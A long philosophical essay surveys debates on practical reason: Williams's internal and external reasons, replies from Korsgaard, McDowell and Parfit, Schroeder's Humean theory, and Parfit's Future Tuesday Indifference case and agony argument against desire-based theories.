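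Fehige's own theory faces this problem too. He suggests, roughly, that something matters to us if we would be pleased when we fully pictured it. But a person might be pleased only because of a drug, or fail to be pleased because of a foul mood or long habit. He therefore proposes asking how the person would feel in a cool hour, sober and undisturbed, and openly says that we can adjust the details until the concept serves our purposes. That is a sensible way to build a concept, but it also supports Enoch's objection, because we have to decide which conditions count as disturbances. If we decide by looking at which desires result, our view of what is worth wanting has shaped the test, even though the theory was supposed to do without such a view.

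### Deliberating without a higher end

All these corrections change what a person knows or how well their desires fit together. Some philosophers think we can also deliberate about final ends without measuring them against any further end. The title of Aurel Kolnai's essay "Deliberation Is of Ends" reverses Aristotle's remark. When two routes to the same goal differ only in speed, we need only calculate. We start to deliberate when taking the faster route would mean giving up something else we care about, and then we are weighing ends against each other.

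David Wiggins, who defended the broad reading of Aristotle on "the things toward the ends", thinks the hardest problems usually begin with a vague end. A person wants an interesting holiday or a satisfying profession, and has to work out what would count as one. Suppose Hana wants to be a good friend to Paul, who is seriously ill and has asked her not to tell his sister. She has to decide whether keeping the secret is part of being a good friend. This is a question about what her end consists of, not about a means to it, as a bus ride is a means to visiting him.

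Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) turns this into a general method. To specify an end is to replace it with a more definite one, so that whatever satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one. Hana might settle on "being loyal to Paul in everything except what would harm his family". She can defend this end by showing that it fits her other commitments better than the alternatives do, and she may revise those commitments in turn. She doesn't need to weigh loyalty against honesty on a single scale.

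An instrumentalist could say that Hana is only finding out how to get what she already wanted. But her original desire may have been too vague to favour one answer, in which case she reasons her way to an end that her desires didn't already contain, and this is more than fitting means to ends. Whether it goes beyond instrumentalism depends on what makes one specification better than another. If a specification is better only because it fits her other ends, the method extends the demand for coherence, and an end can be mistaken only in relation to the rest. If some ideas of friendship are better than others even when they fit equally well, Hana's reasoning depends on a standard other than her desires. Either way, specification gives little basis for criticising the grass-counter's end. He may have to decide whether clover counts as grass, but he can do that without asking why he counts.

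David Schmidtz's "Choosing Ends" explains how someone could have a reason to acquire a completely new final end. Suppose Victor has retired, finds that nothing matters much to him, and wants something to live for. He joins a group of beekeepers, and after a year he cares about his bees for their own sake. Schmidtz calls Victor's original end, having something to live for, maieutic, from the Greek for midwifery, because one achieves it by coming to have other ends. Victor doesn't look after the bees in order to have something to live for. If he did, he wouldn't have found it yet. But he can justify having taken up beekeeping on the grounds that it gave him something to live for.

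This is a real insight into how people choose careers and hobbies, and instrumentalists can accept all of it. It falls under the exception in Fehige's definition, because Victor started with a desire and a new final end satisfied it. But the argument is limited, because any sufficiently absorbing end would have satisfied that desire. If bees had bored him and grass had not, Schmidtz's argument would have given him the same reason to devote himself to lawns.

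Elijah Millgram breaks with instrumentalism more clearly. His dissertation *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* describes three ways of reasoning about what to want. We can learn what the objects of our desires are really like and find that the desires are incompatible. We can adjust our ends through love or friendship. We can also attend to pleasure to find out which things are desirable in themselves. Instrumentalists can accommodate incompatible desires, as they do other clashes, but the claim about pleasure poses a greater challenge to their view.

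Imagine that, while snow covers the lawns, the grass-counter agrees to help his neighbour repair a clock. He expects to be bored but enjoys it, and concludes that repairing clocks is worth doing for its own sake. An instrumentalist will say that he already wanted pleasure and has found a new source of it. On Millgram's view, his pleasure is more like evidence about repairing clocks, as the taste of milk can be evidence that it is fresh.

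We can separate these explanations by supposing he learns that his neighbour put a drug in his tea that makes everything delightful. If all he wanted was pleasure, the news needn't trouble him. If he had taken his pleasure as a sign that repairing clocks is worthwhile, he should now doubt that conclusion, as many of us would. Other feelings can be mistaken in this way too. Wallace and Kiesewetter observe that fear is fitting when we are in danger and misplaced when we know that something is harmless, although we don't usually become afraid by deliberating.

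We treat pleasure as evidence, but that doesn't prove it is evidence of anything. If it is, then someone can be wrong about a final end in much the way they can be wrong about an ordinary fact, and instrumentalism is false. Even so, Millgram's method works only if the agent has had the right experiences. Rawls's grass-counter has only ever enjoyed counting grass, so all his evidence supports continuing to count it.

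## Do an agent's reasons depend on what it wants?

None of these methods gives the grass-counter a reason to take up something better, and on a desire-based theory of reasons this is because he has none. Bernard Williams (1979) gives the most influential argument for a view of this kind in *Internal and external reasons*. He begins with an ambiguity in sentences like "Owen has a reason to join the army". On what Williams calls the internal interpretation, the speaker means that joining would serve some motive of Owen's, and will take the remark back on learning that Owen has no such motive. On the external interpretation, the truth of the sentence doesn't depend on Owen's motives.

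Williams argues that only internal claims about reasons are ever true, a view called reasons internalism. It differs from judgement internalism, which is about people who already judge that they ought to do something.

### Petrol, gin and a family of soldiers

According to the simplest internal theory, people have a reason to do whatever would serve one of their desires. Williams thinks this is too crude. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain why, and he acts rationally relative to that belief, but he has no reason to drink it. A desire gives someone no reason to act if it rests on a false belief, or if they are wrong about what would satisfy it. Williams also allows for reasons that people don't know about, like the grass-counter's reason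 to visit the superb lawn one street away.

Williams calls everything in a person that can motivate them their "subjective motivational set", or S. It includes loyalties, long-term projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction as well as ordinary desires, and none of these has to be selfish. He also defines deliberation broadly. A person can work out how to fit two projects into one week, which of two things matters more to them, or what would make an evening entertaining. Vividly imagining something can also make them start or stop wanting it. In Williams's later formula, a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads from their S to doing it.

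This rules out any reason that no such route could reach. Suppose a man needs medicine but has no interest in his health, has made no mistake about the facts, and would stay indifferent however long he deliberated. Williams accepts that this man has no reason to take it. He adds that we seldom know all this about anybody, and that when we insist such a person does have a reason, we may be assuming that deep down he wants to be well.

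His main example is Owen Wingrave, from a Henry James story that Benjamin Britten made into an opera. Owen's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that he must join the army too. He hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they wouldn't take it back on learning that nothing in his S could lead him to do so. Williams argues against them roughly as follows:

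1. If something is a reason for action, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did.
2. The mere truth of an external claim can't explain an action. If the family is right, the claim was already true while Owen was refusing to enlist. To act for this reason, he would have to believe in it.
3. If he did believe that the family tradition was a reason to enlist, he would have some motivation to enlist, and so an internal reason. Anyone who defends external reasons must therefore explain how he could come to believe it.
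4. Stirring speeches might persuade him, but that isn't enough. He has to acquire the motivation by thinking about the matter correctly. So the external claim implies that rational deliberation would motivate Owen to enlist, whatever his motivations had been before.
5. But deliberation needs a motivation to start from. If Owen could get from his present S to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If he couldn't, he has nothing from which to deliberate his way there.

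Williams concludes that external claims are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else. We can still call people cruel, selfish or imprudent, and say that things would be better if they changed. But he calls it "bluff" to say that they are also irrational when nothing in their S supports changing.

Philosophers often sum up Williams's argument by saying that a reason must be able to explain action. This requires only that someone could act for the reason. A passer-by could wade into the pond because a child is drowning, so the child's danger meets the requirement even if the grass-counter ignores it. To show that the grass-counter has no reason to wade in, Williams also needs the last two steps, which are about what rational deliberation could lead this particular man to do.

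### What rationality might include

Christine Korsgaard replied in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). Russell sets out and criticises her essay in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. Korsgaard distinguishes two doubts. Content scepticism is the doubt that reason can determine what we should do, beyond identifying means to our ends. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that reason could motivate us even if it could determine what we should do. Williams seems to argue from a point about motivation to a conclusion about content. Korsgaard argues that this is the wrong way round, because doubts about motivation have no force unless we already have doubts about content.

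Korsgaard agrees with Williams that reasons must be able to motivate, but she thinks this means only that they "must be capable of motivating rational persons". People are not always rational, and rage, grief or illness may keep someone from taking an obvious and easy means to her end. Korsgaard calls this "true irrationality". She also asks us to imagine a creature that could work out what would bring about its ends but was never moved by the discovery. We would say that the creature lacked part of practical rationality, not that there is no reason to take means to ends.

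The grass-counter's indifference to the drowning child therefore fits both Omar's view, that the grass-counter has no reason to help, and Ruth's, that he has one and is irrational to ignore it. Before we could use his indifference to decide between them, we would have to know whether being rational includes responding to a child in danger, which is the question about content that the argument was supposed to answer.

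Korsgaard's reply also applies to the final step, where Williams says that Owen would have nothing to deliberate from. The S of every rational being might contain a capacity to be moved by principles of reason, alongside whatever it happens to want. Deliberation could then start from this capacity and reach ends that serve none of the person's earlier desires.

Williams considered a similar reply, that rational people have a general disposition to do whatever they believe there is reason to do. He objected that this reply relies on a belief whose content is what we were trying to understand. Korsgaard can avoid this objection. People who draw a conclusion from premises don't usually form the belief that they have a reason to draw it. Similarly, a rational person might go straight from seeing that a child is drowning to wanting to help.

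Russell thinks Korsgaard's account still leaves something out. She can explain why reason sometimes fails to move people, for instance because of grief, but when it succeeds she says only that they were rational. He compares this to explaining why damp wood failed to catch fire without explaining how a flame lights anything. Korsgaard replies that nobody asks for a special mechanism to explain how sound arguments convince rational people. Russell thinks this comparison fails because actions, unlike beliefs, change the world. He notes that Kant himself thought it a fundamental problem to explain how pure reason could cause anything.

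It is reasonable to ask for this explanation, but lacking one doesn't show that reason can't move people. Most of us reasonably believe that fire burns things without being able to explain how it works. Russell has shown that Korsgaard's account of motivation is incomplete, but this doesn't rescue Williams's argument, which was meant to rule out motivation by reason. Finlay (2006), in *The Reasons That Matter*, makes the related point that we can't settle whether a belief about reasons can cause a new desire by examining the concept of a reason, because that is an empirical question.

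Korsgaard's reply is purely defensive, however, because it doesn't show that any principle of reason requires the grass-counter to help. Kong (2012) explains in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* that Korsgaard later tried to find such principles in what being an agent involves. If she succeeded, moral reasons would be internal reasons for everyone, and Williams's formula could be true without making anyone's reasons depend on what they happen to want.

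### Seeing a reason without being argued into it

John McDowell, in "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995), rejects the fourth step. He accepts that Owen would have to come to see the matter correctly, but not that correct deliberation would have to be what brings this about. A good upbringing teaches children to notice when others are hurt or embarrassed, but not through arguments that start from what they already want. An adult who missed this upbringing might need something more like a conversion than an argument.

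Suppose the grass-counter breaks his leg, and for two months his neighbour brings him soup and stays to talk. By the end he notices when she is tired, and he wants her to be less lonely. No argument from his earlier motivations would have led him to want this. But that doesn't show that he is mistaken now, or that her loneliness didn't matter before he noticed it. People often learn to hear what is good in a kind of music in a similar way, by hearing a lot of it.

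Williams can't easily dismiss such changes, because he says there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. He can reply that this vagueness is harmless, since it only makes it vague which reasons people have. But then he can't rely on a sharp line between deliberating and coming to see things differently when he argues that no rational process could reach an external reason.

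Owen's family could say the same, which is a difficulty for McDowell. A few years at a military academy might well teach Owen to care about the honour of the regiment, and the family would say that he had finally seen sense. To tell learning from indoctrination, we need some view of which reasons there really are. McDowell can accept this, because he is only showing that Williams's argument doesn't rule out external reasons, not trying to prove to a sceptic that they exist.

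The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two replies as different views about whom a reason must be able to motivate. For Korsgaard it is a practically rational person, and for McDowell it is an ideally virtuous one. A recovering gambler poses a problem for McDowell's condition. The gambler has good reason to take the long way home to avoid the casino, but a perfectly virtuous person would feel no temptation and so would not need the detour. One remedy is to ask what the virtuous person would want the gambler to do, as Railton asked what a better-informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink.

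### Are they talking about the same thing?

Derek Parfit argues in *Normativity* that Williams never considers his opponents' claim. Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly and would go on doing so however well he deliberated. He asks what we add by saying that this man has a reason to be kinder, once we have said that it would be better if he were. Parfit answers that we add the claim that he has a reason, meaning that his wife's unhappiness counts in favour of his treating her better, whether or not he could ever be brought to care.

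Williams finds this obscure. He says his own conception of a reason is already normative, because telling people what they would be motivated to do if they knew more corrects their factual beliefs. Parfit thinks this is too weak to count as normative. Suppose someone tells the man, correctly, that if he knew how frightened his wife was, he would enjoy bullying her even more. This adds to his beliefs and predicts his motivation, but it doesn't give him anything that counts in favour of bullying her. Williams can reply that the motivation must come from sound deliberation, not merely from learning the facts. But if nothing in the man's S would lead him to condemn his enjoyment, Williams seems to have to accept that the man has a reason to bully her.

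Williams also asks what effect external reasons would have on a committed Nazi, or what leverage they would give us. Parfit replies that when we claim that other people have reasons, our aim is "not influence, but truth". It would be odd to say that the Nazis did nothing wrong because the wrongness of their acts didn't move them. Someone who believes in external reasons can make the same claim about self-interest. Parfit thinks the man who doesn't care about his health still has reasons to care about his future. In an earlier paper, *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) concludes that we should regard all reasons as external.

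Parfit thinks we can explain the concept of a reason only by using other normative concepts. He compares it with the concepts of time and necessity, which we also can't explain in other terms. Finlay thinks this limit is a real problem for Parfit's view. He imagines Annie, who wants to jump off a cliff whenever she thinks of horses. Her thoughts of horses move her, but they plainly aren't reasons to jump, so a theory must explain why we ought to be guided by some considerations and not others. An internalist can say that a person's reasons bear on things the person already cares about. Parfit says only that reasons count in favour of acting, and Finlay asks why that should matter to someone who doesn't care about anything those reasons bear on.

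Finlay himself proposes that external reasons exist but don't all matter. The rules of etiquette give you a reason to be polite at dinner even if you are rightly trying to offend the host, but you can ignore that reason. On his view, whether a reason matters is relative to someone's concerns, so moral reasons apply to a man with no moral concerns but don't matter to him. This lets us still say that the cruel husband has a reason to be kinder. But Parfit could agree that the wife's unhappiness doesn't matter to the husband and say that it still matters, so the disagreement would now be about the word "matter" instead of the word "reason".

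### Ronnie, Bradley and the iron in your car

One could reject Williams's argument and still think that reasons depend on desires, because that best explains the reasons we have. Mark Schroeder defends the view this way. In his example, Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand being near it. There will be dancing at a party tonight, which is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away. The difference seems to come from their psychology. Schroeder proposes that all reasons have the same kind of explanation as Ronnie's. McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, calls Schroeder's book *Slaves of the Passions* the most systematic defence yet of a broadly Humean view of reasons.

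Roughly, Schroeder says that a fact R is a reason for someone to do A when the person desires some outcome p, and R helps explain why doing A would promote p. So Ronnie's reason is that there will be dancing. His desire is the background condition that makes this fact a reason, but it isn't part of the reason, so he can just think about the dancing when deciding what to do. This is an improvement on simpler theories, which seem to imply that people should think about their own desires when making decisions.

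Critics say that desire-based theories give people too few reasons, because a person who doesn't care about others would have no reason to help them. Schroeder answers that some reasons belong to everyone because almost any desire supports them. Whatever you want, for example, you are more likely to get it if you can tell which of your beliefs are true. He hopes moral reasons are like this too. If they are, they depend on our having desires, but hardly on which ones.

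Suppose that if the child drowns in the pond, the police will close the park and the grass-counter will lose an afternoon's counting. Then the child's danger helps explain why wading in would promote what he wants, so by Schroeder's definition it is a reason for him to wade in. But this makes the reason seem very weak, about as strong as his reason to prevent a burst pipe from closing the park.

Schroeder avoids this by rejecting what he calls Proportionalism, the view that a reason is stronger the stronger the desire behind it and the better the action would promote what one desires. He holds that a reason's weight depends on how much weight there is reason to give it in deliberation. A reason based on a weak desire could therefore outweigh one based on a strong desire.

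The second half of this answer is meant to address the opposite complaint, that the theory gives people far too many reasons. In Schroeder's example, your car contains your recommended daily amount of iron, so the theory implies that if you want to get enough iron, you have a reason to eat your car. Schroeder accepts this but says the reason is too poor to be worth mentioning, much as Raz did about killing yourself to avoid hunger. *Weighting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2007) explains that the force of both complaints depends on assuming Proportionalism. If a strong enough craving always produced a strong reason, Marta's reason to collect left-hand gloves could be too strong to dismiss in this way.

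This seems a good answer for cars and gloves, but it is less convincing when the desire is malicious. Finlay describes Jill, who has a strong urge to ram the car that cut her off. She may admit to the urge but deny that she has any reason to act on it. Schroeder has to say that she has a reason, though a tiny one. We might test this by asking whether her urge could break a tie, as even a tiny reason should. But the reasons against ramming a car are so strong that Jill never faces a tie, so our feeling that her urge counts for nothing doesn't rule out that it counts for very little.

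Whether these reasons are tiny depends on Schroeder's account of weight, which his critics have focused on. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* (2016) argues that Humeans should keep Proportionalism after all. *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2013) argues that Schroeder's account of weight faces a problem of vacuity. Such a problem could arise because we compare two reasons by looking at the reasons for giving more weight to each. If there are some on both sides, we have to compare those in turn, and we reach an answer only if one side eventually runs out, which the definition of a reason doesn't guarantee.

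Even if that problem has a solution, the pond case raises a difficulty for Schroeder's explanation of shared reasons. Suppose that if the child drowned, the police would clear everyone else out of the park, which would help the grass-counter by letting him count in peace for the rest of the day. Schroeder may well find another way in which a rescue would promote something the man wants, since he lets even slight promotion count, and he may even be able to show that the resulting reason is weighty. But the search seems irrelevant, because the child's danger would be just as good a reason to wade in whatever the police did to the park.

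## Are some final ends irrational whatever the agent wants?

Realists say that the child's danger gives the grass-counter a reason to wade in, whatever he wants. This rarely persuades people who hold desire-based theories, because many of them accept that a man with no concern for others has no reason to help them. Ordinary choices don't settle the matter either. Parfit (2001) points out in *Rationality and Reasons* that most of what people want is worth achieving, so both kinds of theory usually agree that people have some reason to pursue it, but disagree about why. Realists have therefore looked for ends that seem to have nothing in their favor, even from the point of view of the person who has them.

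### Mud and radios

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines you telling someone that you want a saucer of mud. They would probably ask what for. If you said that you just wanted it, and not for anything, they would keep looking for whatever made the mud seem desirable to you. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or you find it delightful, or you would like to have something to call your own. If you rejected every such suggestion, Anscombe would doubt that anyone could understand you as wanting the mud at all, rather than conclude that your desire was foolish.

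Anscombe uses the example to show that people want things because they see some good in them, though they may be wrong that it is good. For example, she thinks a Nazi makes his aim intelligible by saying that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour killing Jews. The grass-counter easily passes her test by saying that he enjoys counting. A man who counted joylessly and saw nothing good in it would fail, though critics like Wallace think that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good.

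In Warren Quinn's example about reasons, a man tries to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that he acts intentionally. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. Quinn can't see that the man has any reason to turn on a radio, even one within easy reach. If desires are just states that dispose people to act, this man wants to turn on radios, and the simplest desire-based theory implies that he has a reason to do it.

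Smithies and Weiss defend Quinn's verdict by considering what the man could learn from reflection. He would have to watch his own behaviour even to learn that he had the disposition, and knowing about it wouldn't give him anything to say in favour of turning on radios. They think that people have a reason, in the sense that bears on what it is rational for them to do, only if reflection alone could make it rational for them to believe that they have it. A Humean might reply that when the man discovers his disposition, he discovers a reason. But this is hard to believe if you imagine yourself in a department store, switching on forty radios that you have no wish to hear.

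Quinn thought the man lacked any sense that turning on radios is good in some way, while Smithies and Weiss think he lacks a feeling of attraction. They argue that desires provide reasons only because they dispose us to have such feelings, and that the man therefore has no real desire to turn on radios. If he came to love the glow of the dials, they would say he had some reason to turn the radios on, whether or not glowing dials are worth loving. So the example counts against crude desire-based theories, but not against those with a richer idea of desire, such as Sinhababu's, on which desires affect pleasure and attention as well as action.

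### The man who ignores Tuesdays

The best-known example comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. A hedonist cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain and enjoys pleasure like anyone else, but beforehand he is completely indifferent to what he will feel that day. He would therefore choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesdays are only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit concludes that his pattern of concern is irrational, because the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. (Nick Bostrom later used the case in writing about intelligence and goals, as *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not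 Obviously True* mentions.)

Parfit calls very few desires irrational, even though he uses the word for anything open to rational criticism. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is making a mistake. Someone who chooses the worse of two pains may be doing penance or trying to become tougher. Parfit even defends lovers who are said to leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy, since they may want their lives to end at the best point. Nagel gives the example of a person who would simply like there to be parsley on the moon, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim.

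Parfit's clearest examples of irrationality involve arbitrary lines. One man cares half as much about anything more than a year away, so he would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time over two weeks in eleven months' time. Another gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of him but nothing to those a quarter of a mile further on. Both are crude versions of common attitudes, since many people care less about the distant future and more about their own community. Oddly, though, Parfit says that a man who cares about nobody else may be deplorable without being irrational, so the man who helps only his near neighbours is irrational while a man who helps nobody need not be.

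This suggests that the fault might be a kind of incoherence, as Omar thought when he criticised caring only about children in the north half of the park. Michael Smith takes this view of the Tuesday man, whose desires he thinks are less unified than they could be. Parfit replies that we all draw lines. Most people prefer one ordeal to another if it will be less painful, and nobody calls that arbitrary. To explain why drawing the line at Tuesday is different, we have to say that being less painful is a reason to prefer an ordeal and being on a Tuesday is not. Parfit thinks desire-based theorists can't say this.

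Dreier's defence of Maurice, who ranked his holidays in an apparent circle, makes Smith's position harder to defend. Dreier allowed Maurice to distinguish between two ways of staying at home if he really cared about the difference. The Tuesday man really cares about the difference between Tuesdays and other days. If coherence requires only that people's preferences fit what they care about, he seems coherent.

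### When the facts are wrong

It matters that the Tuesday man has no false beliefs, because Parfit separates what people have reason to want, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for them to want, which depends on their beliefs. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, though you have no reason to jump. If a dangerous treatment would save your life but you don't know that it would, you have most reason to take it, but taking it would be irrational.

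Suppose Rosa also chooses the Tuesday operation over the Wednesday one, because she believes that the hospital gives anaesthetics only on Tuesdays. In fact it has run out of them, and the operation will be agony. Parfit's distinction implies that Rosa has a strong reason not to want the Tuesday operation, but that she is rational to want it. The Tuesday man has the same reason against the same choice, but he is irrational because none of his beliefs, if true, would count in favour of it.

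A harder case is a smoker who wants to smoke because he believes, against all his evidence, that it is good for his health. Parfit says that his desire is rational, because if the belief were true it would give him a sufficient reason to smoke. *Inherited Irrationality* (2009) objects that we should judge his desire by his evidence, which makes clear that he has every reason not to smoke. We would certainly call it stupid of him to smoke. But Parfit's description has the advantage of showing that he went wrong in forming his belief, and then wanted what it would make sense to want if the belief were true. The Tuesday man, by contrast, went wrong in what he wanted, a kind of mistake that instrumentalists say is impossible.

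Parfit has to mean beliefs about ordinary facts, such as whether there are anaesthetics. If the belief that pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter could also make a desire rational, people could make any end rational by believing it was worth pursuing.

### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit develops the thought behind the Tuesday example into an argument against all desire-based theories of reasons. According to Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, it is the only one of Parfit's arguments against these theories that he calls decisive. Parfit doesn't think that any sensation is bad in itself. When people are in pain, what is bad is being in the state of having a sensation they dislike, and agony is an extreme case of this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

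1. A person could know that some event will cause them agony later and yet, even after ideal deliberation, have no present desire that avoiding it would serve.
2. If all reasons depend on present desires, including those that people would have after ideal deliberation, this person has no reason to avoid the agony.
3. Everyone has a reason to avoid future agony.
4. So it is false that all reasons depend on present desires.

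One might reject the first premise because nobody could be in agony without wanting it to stop. Parfit accepts this about present agony, but denies that everyone must want to avoid future agony. Someone may believe that their conduct will send them to hell, and know how badly they will want to get out, without being moved at all today. Sobel agrees that this is possible. A vivid idea of the pain would move most such people, but perhaps not all.

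The third premise is much harder to deny than the claim that everyone has a reason to be moral. Nihilists, who think there are no normative reasons, will deny it, but they also reject desire-based theories. Defenders of those theories must either say that some people have no reason to avoid agony or dispute the second premise.

### Counting the sufferer's later dislike

Sobel tries to avoid the second premise by counting what the person will feel later. The Tuesday man will hate the operation while it happens, and Sobel thinks a desire-based theory can treat this dislike as a source of reasons.

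Parfit objects that disliking a sensation isn't a desire. He argues that it makes no sense to talk of fulfilling a dislike, as we can a desire, and that we can want things in the future but dislike only the sensations we are having. According to Sobel, these points show only that disliking a pain is different from wanting not to be in a state that one dislikes. Both might still be kinds of desire. Many of these theories also say that desires carry more authority when they are well informed. If so, our likes and dislikes of present sensations should carry a great deal of authority, since we know exactly what those sensations are like.

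Parfit himself holds that you have a reason to take cold showers if you like them, but no reason to like them. He therefore accepts that attitudes we have no reason to hold can give us reasons to act, which helps Sobel. Sobel had argued earlier, in *Pain for Objectivists* (2005), that neither Parfit nor Scanlon had a plausible alternative to explaining reasons of taste in terms of desires.

Sobel then proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle to connect what the man will feel on Tuesday with his reasons now. Under this principle, if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help your later self get it. The man will have a reason on Tuesday to avoid the pain, so he has a reason now to book the Wednesday operation.

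Parfit thinks that desire-based theorists can appeal only to present desires. Sobel replies that a principle of helping people get whatever they care about over time doesn't specify what is worth wanting, whereas a principle requiring everyone to help those in distress might serve nothing that a particular person cares about. If Parfit still refuses to call a theory with the first principle subjective, Sobel is happy to give up the name, since all our reasons would still come from concerns that we have no reason to have.

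One might ask why people must now take account of their own future concerns if they needn't take account of other people's. Parfit himself used a similar argument in 1984 against the theory that people should always do what is best for themselves. That theory lets me ignore other people's desires but not my own desires at other times, and he thought it should treat other people and other times alike. Sobel answers that a theory of reasons is about agents, who last for years. The man who wakes up on Tuesday is the man who booked the operation, so the dislike he feels then counts as his own in a way that a stranger's doesn't.

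Another worry is that if future desires give us reasons now, past desires should too. A child may want to drive a fire engine when she is fifty, but if she has lost interest by then, her old wish gives her no reason to. Sobel can explain this by saying that reasons ultimately come only from what people want at a time for that same time. At fifty she doesn't want to drive a fire engine, so she has no reason then that the principle could pass back to her childhood.

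Future desires that a person now finds repugnant are harder for Sobel to deal with. Suppose Karl knows he will become cruel and want to torture people. The principle seems to give him a reason now to make it easier for his later self to do so. Sobel admits that such cases are difficult and leaves them aside. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, argues that desire-based theorists can use future desires to answer Parfit only by accepting an otherwise implausible view about which future desires count. One possible restriction is to count only people's attitudes to their own sensations. That would exclude Karl's desire to torture people, but a desire-based theorist would have to explain why attitudes to one's own sensations are special, and a tempting explanation is that suffering is bad.

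The agony argument is therefore strong against theories that rely only on present desires, such as Williams's, which Sobel suspects was Parfit's real target. But it doesn't show that any reason is independent of all our attitudes. On Parfit's account, agony always involves intense dislike. So whenever realists say that someone has a reason to avoid future agony, Sobel can say that the reason comes from the dislike the person would feel.

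### Does the Tuesday man still look mistaken?

Sharon Street, a constructivist, accepts that some people have no reason to avoid agony. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, constructivists deny that there are facts about reasons independent of our deliberation, but accept that real norms arise from the agent's own will or point of view. For Street, an agent's reasons depend entirely on what that particular agent values, so a fully coherent Tuesday man has no reason to avoid pain on future Tuesdays. Street argues in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that this no longer seems absurd once we describe him in detail.

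*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that Street considers two ways of filling in the story. In the first, the man's concerns change at midnight, and when Tuesday comes he bitterly regrets his decision. If he is a coherent planner, he will foresee this, so on Monday he will have to pay the surgeon in advance, hide the painkillers and arrange for someone to lock the door, because on Tuesday he will do anything to get out. He then seems more like a ruthless enemy of his Tuesday self than like someone who has overlooked a reason. In the second, he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is having it, so he isn't in agony by Parfit's definition, and it is sensible of him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

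The same piece argues for a third interpretation, which does seem possible. In this version, the man hates the pain on Tuesday as much as anyone would but still stands by his choice. Between screams, he says he would rather have this today than a headache tomorrow. He has no inner conflict and he really is suffering, so he is probably the best example for a realist.

Street thinks that we find such people mistaken because we imagine someone like us. Any ordinary person who chose agony over a headache would have forgotten something, or would soon regret it. To imagine the coherent man properly, we have to suppose that he doesn't dread Monday nights or feel sorry for himself on Wednesdays. He also can't want anything that a day of agony would spoil, such as being kind to his children on Tuesdays. As we add these details, he becomes stranger, and we may feel less confident that he is making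 a mistake.

But losing confidence that he is mistaken doesn't show that he isn't. We are also bad at judging whether an octopus is happy, and this doesn't show that there is no right answer. Nor does every detail help Street, since his choice can seem worse if we dwell on what the operation is like for him and how easily he could have had the headache instead.

Street's view also has implications that are harder to accept. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer. Street accepts that this Caligula would have most reason to torture people, but adds that the rest of us would have every reason to stop him. She thinks that when we try to imagine such a person, as with the Tuesday man, we hardly ever succeed. Many realists still think the case gives them more reason to reject her theory than to distrust their reaction.

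### Why trust our reactions at all?

Street has another argument for distrusting these reactions. "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) begins with the claim that natural selection has had a huge influence on what people value. We care for our children, return favours and avoid injury, and ancestors who did these things tended to leave more descendants. If we had evolved to live like lions or bees, we would probably value different things. Street asks how this influence is supposed to be related to the independent facts about reasons that realists believe in, and argues that neither answer helps them:

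- If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had pushed our values towards the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide where the boat goes.
- If selection favoured ancestors who could detect these facts, realists are offering a scientific explanation, and there is a better one. Parents who care for their children have more surviving children, whether or not there is any independent reason to care for them.

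The argument applies to agony too. An animal that didn't mind burns would probably die young. So we would expect people to feel certain that they should avoid agony, whether or not this was true independently of their attitudes.

David Enoch and other realists answer that selection could have led our ancestors to value good things without anyone having detected that they were good. If survival is usually good, then selection made our ancestors value something good by making them value what helped them survive. Street objects that this assumes a claim about value when the reliability of such claims is in question. Realists reply that we can't show that our eyes are reliable without relying on things we have seen. The comparison isn't perfect, because the science of vision also explains why we would have seen something different if the objects in front of us had been different, and realists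 can't explain our beliefs about value in this way. Many of them think they don't need to, because basic truths about value, like those of mathematics, couldn't have been different.

Thomas Nagel and Parfit both suggest that natural selection gave us a general ability to reason, which we can use to discover things that were no help to our ancestors. We discovered prime numbers and quantum mechanics this way, and perhaps we can discover reasons too. This answer works best for judgements that selection would not have favoured, such as that a stranger's suffering matters just as much when the stranger is on the other side of the world. It is less convincing for the judgement that one's own agony is worth avoiding, which is the premise Parfit's argument needs.

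Timothy Williamson answers a related claim of Street's differently in *Good as Usual* (2025). Street imagines communities whose evaluative words pick out different properties than ours do, and says there is no independent standard for whose sense of "good" is better. Since the communities are not disagreeing, Williamson asks why both couldn't be stating mind-independent truths. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) sides with Williamson and notes that Richard Boyd made a similar point in 1988. On this view, our minds determine only which property we are talking about.

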